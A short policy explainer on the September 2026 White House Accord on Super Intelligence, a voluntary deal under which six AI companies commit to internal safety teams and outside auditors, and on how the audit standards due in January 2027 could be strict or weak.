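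The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Accord therefore includes two companies that are not on the Commission's list of Code of Practice signatories, Meta and Nvidia.

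Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If these require companies to record the budget, methods and working hours behind each test, auditors could make many of the same checks as an EU inspector. If they specify only who must approve a release, a company could pass its audit after testing a model for an afternoon.
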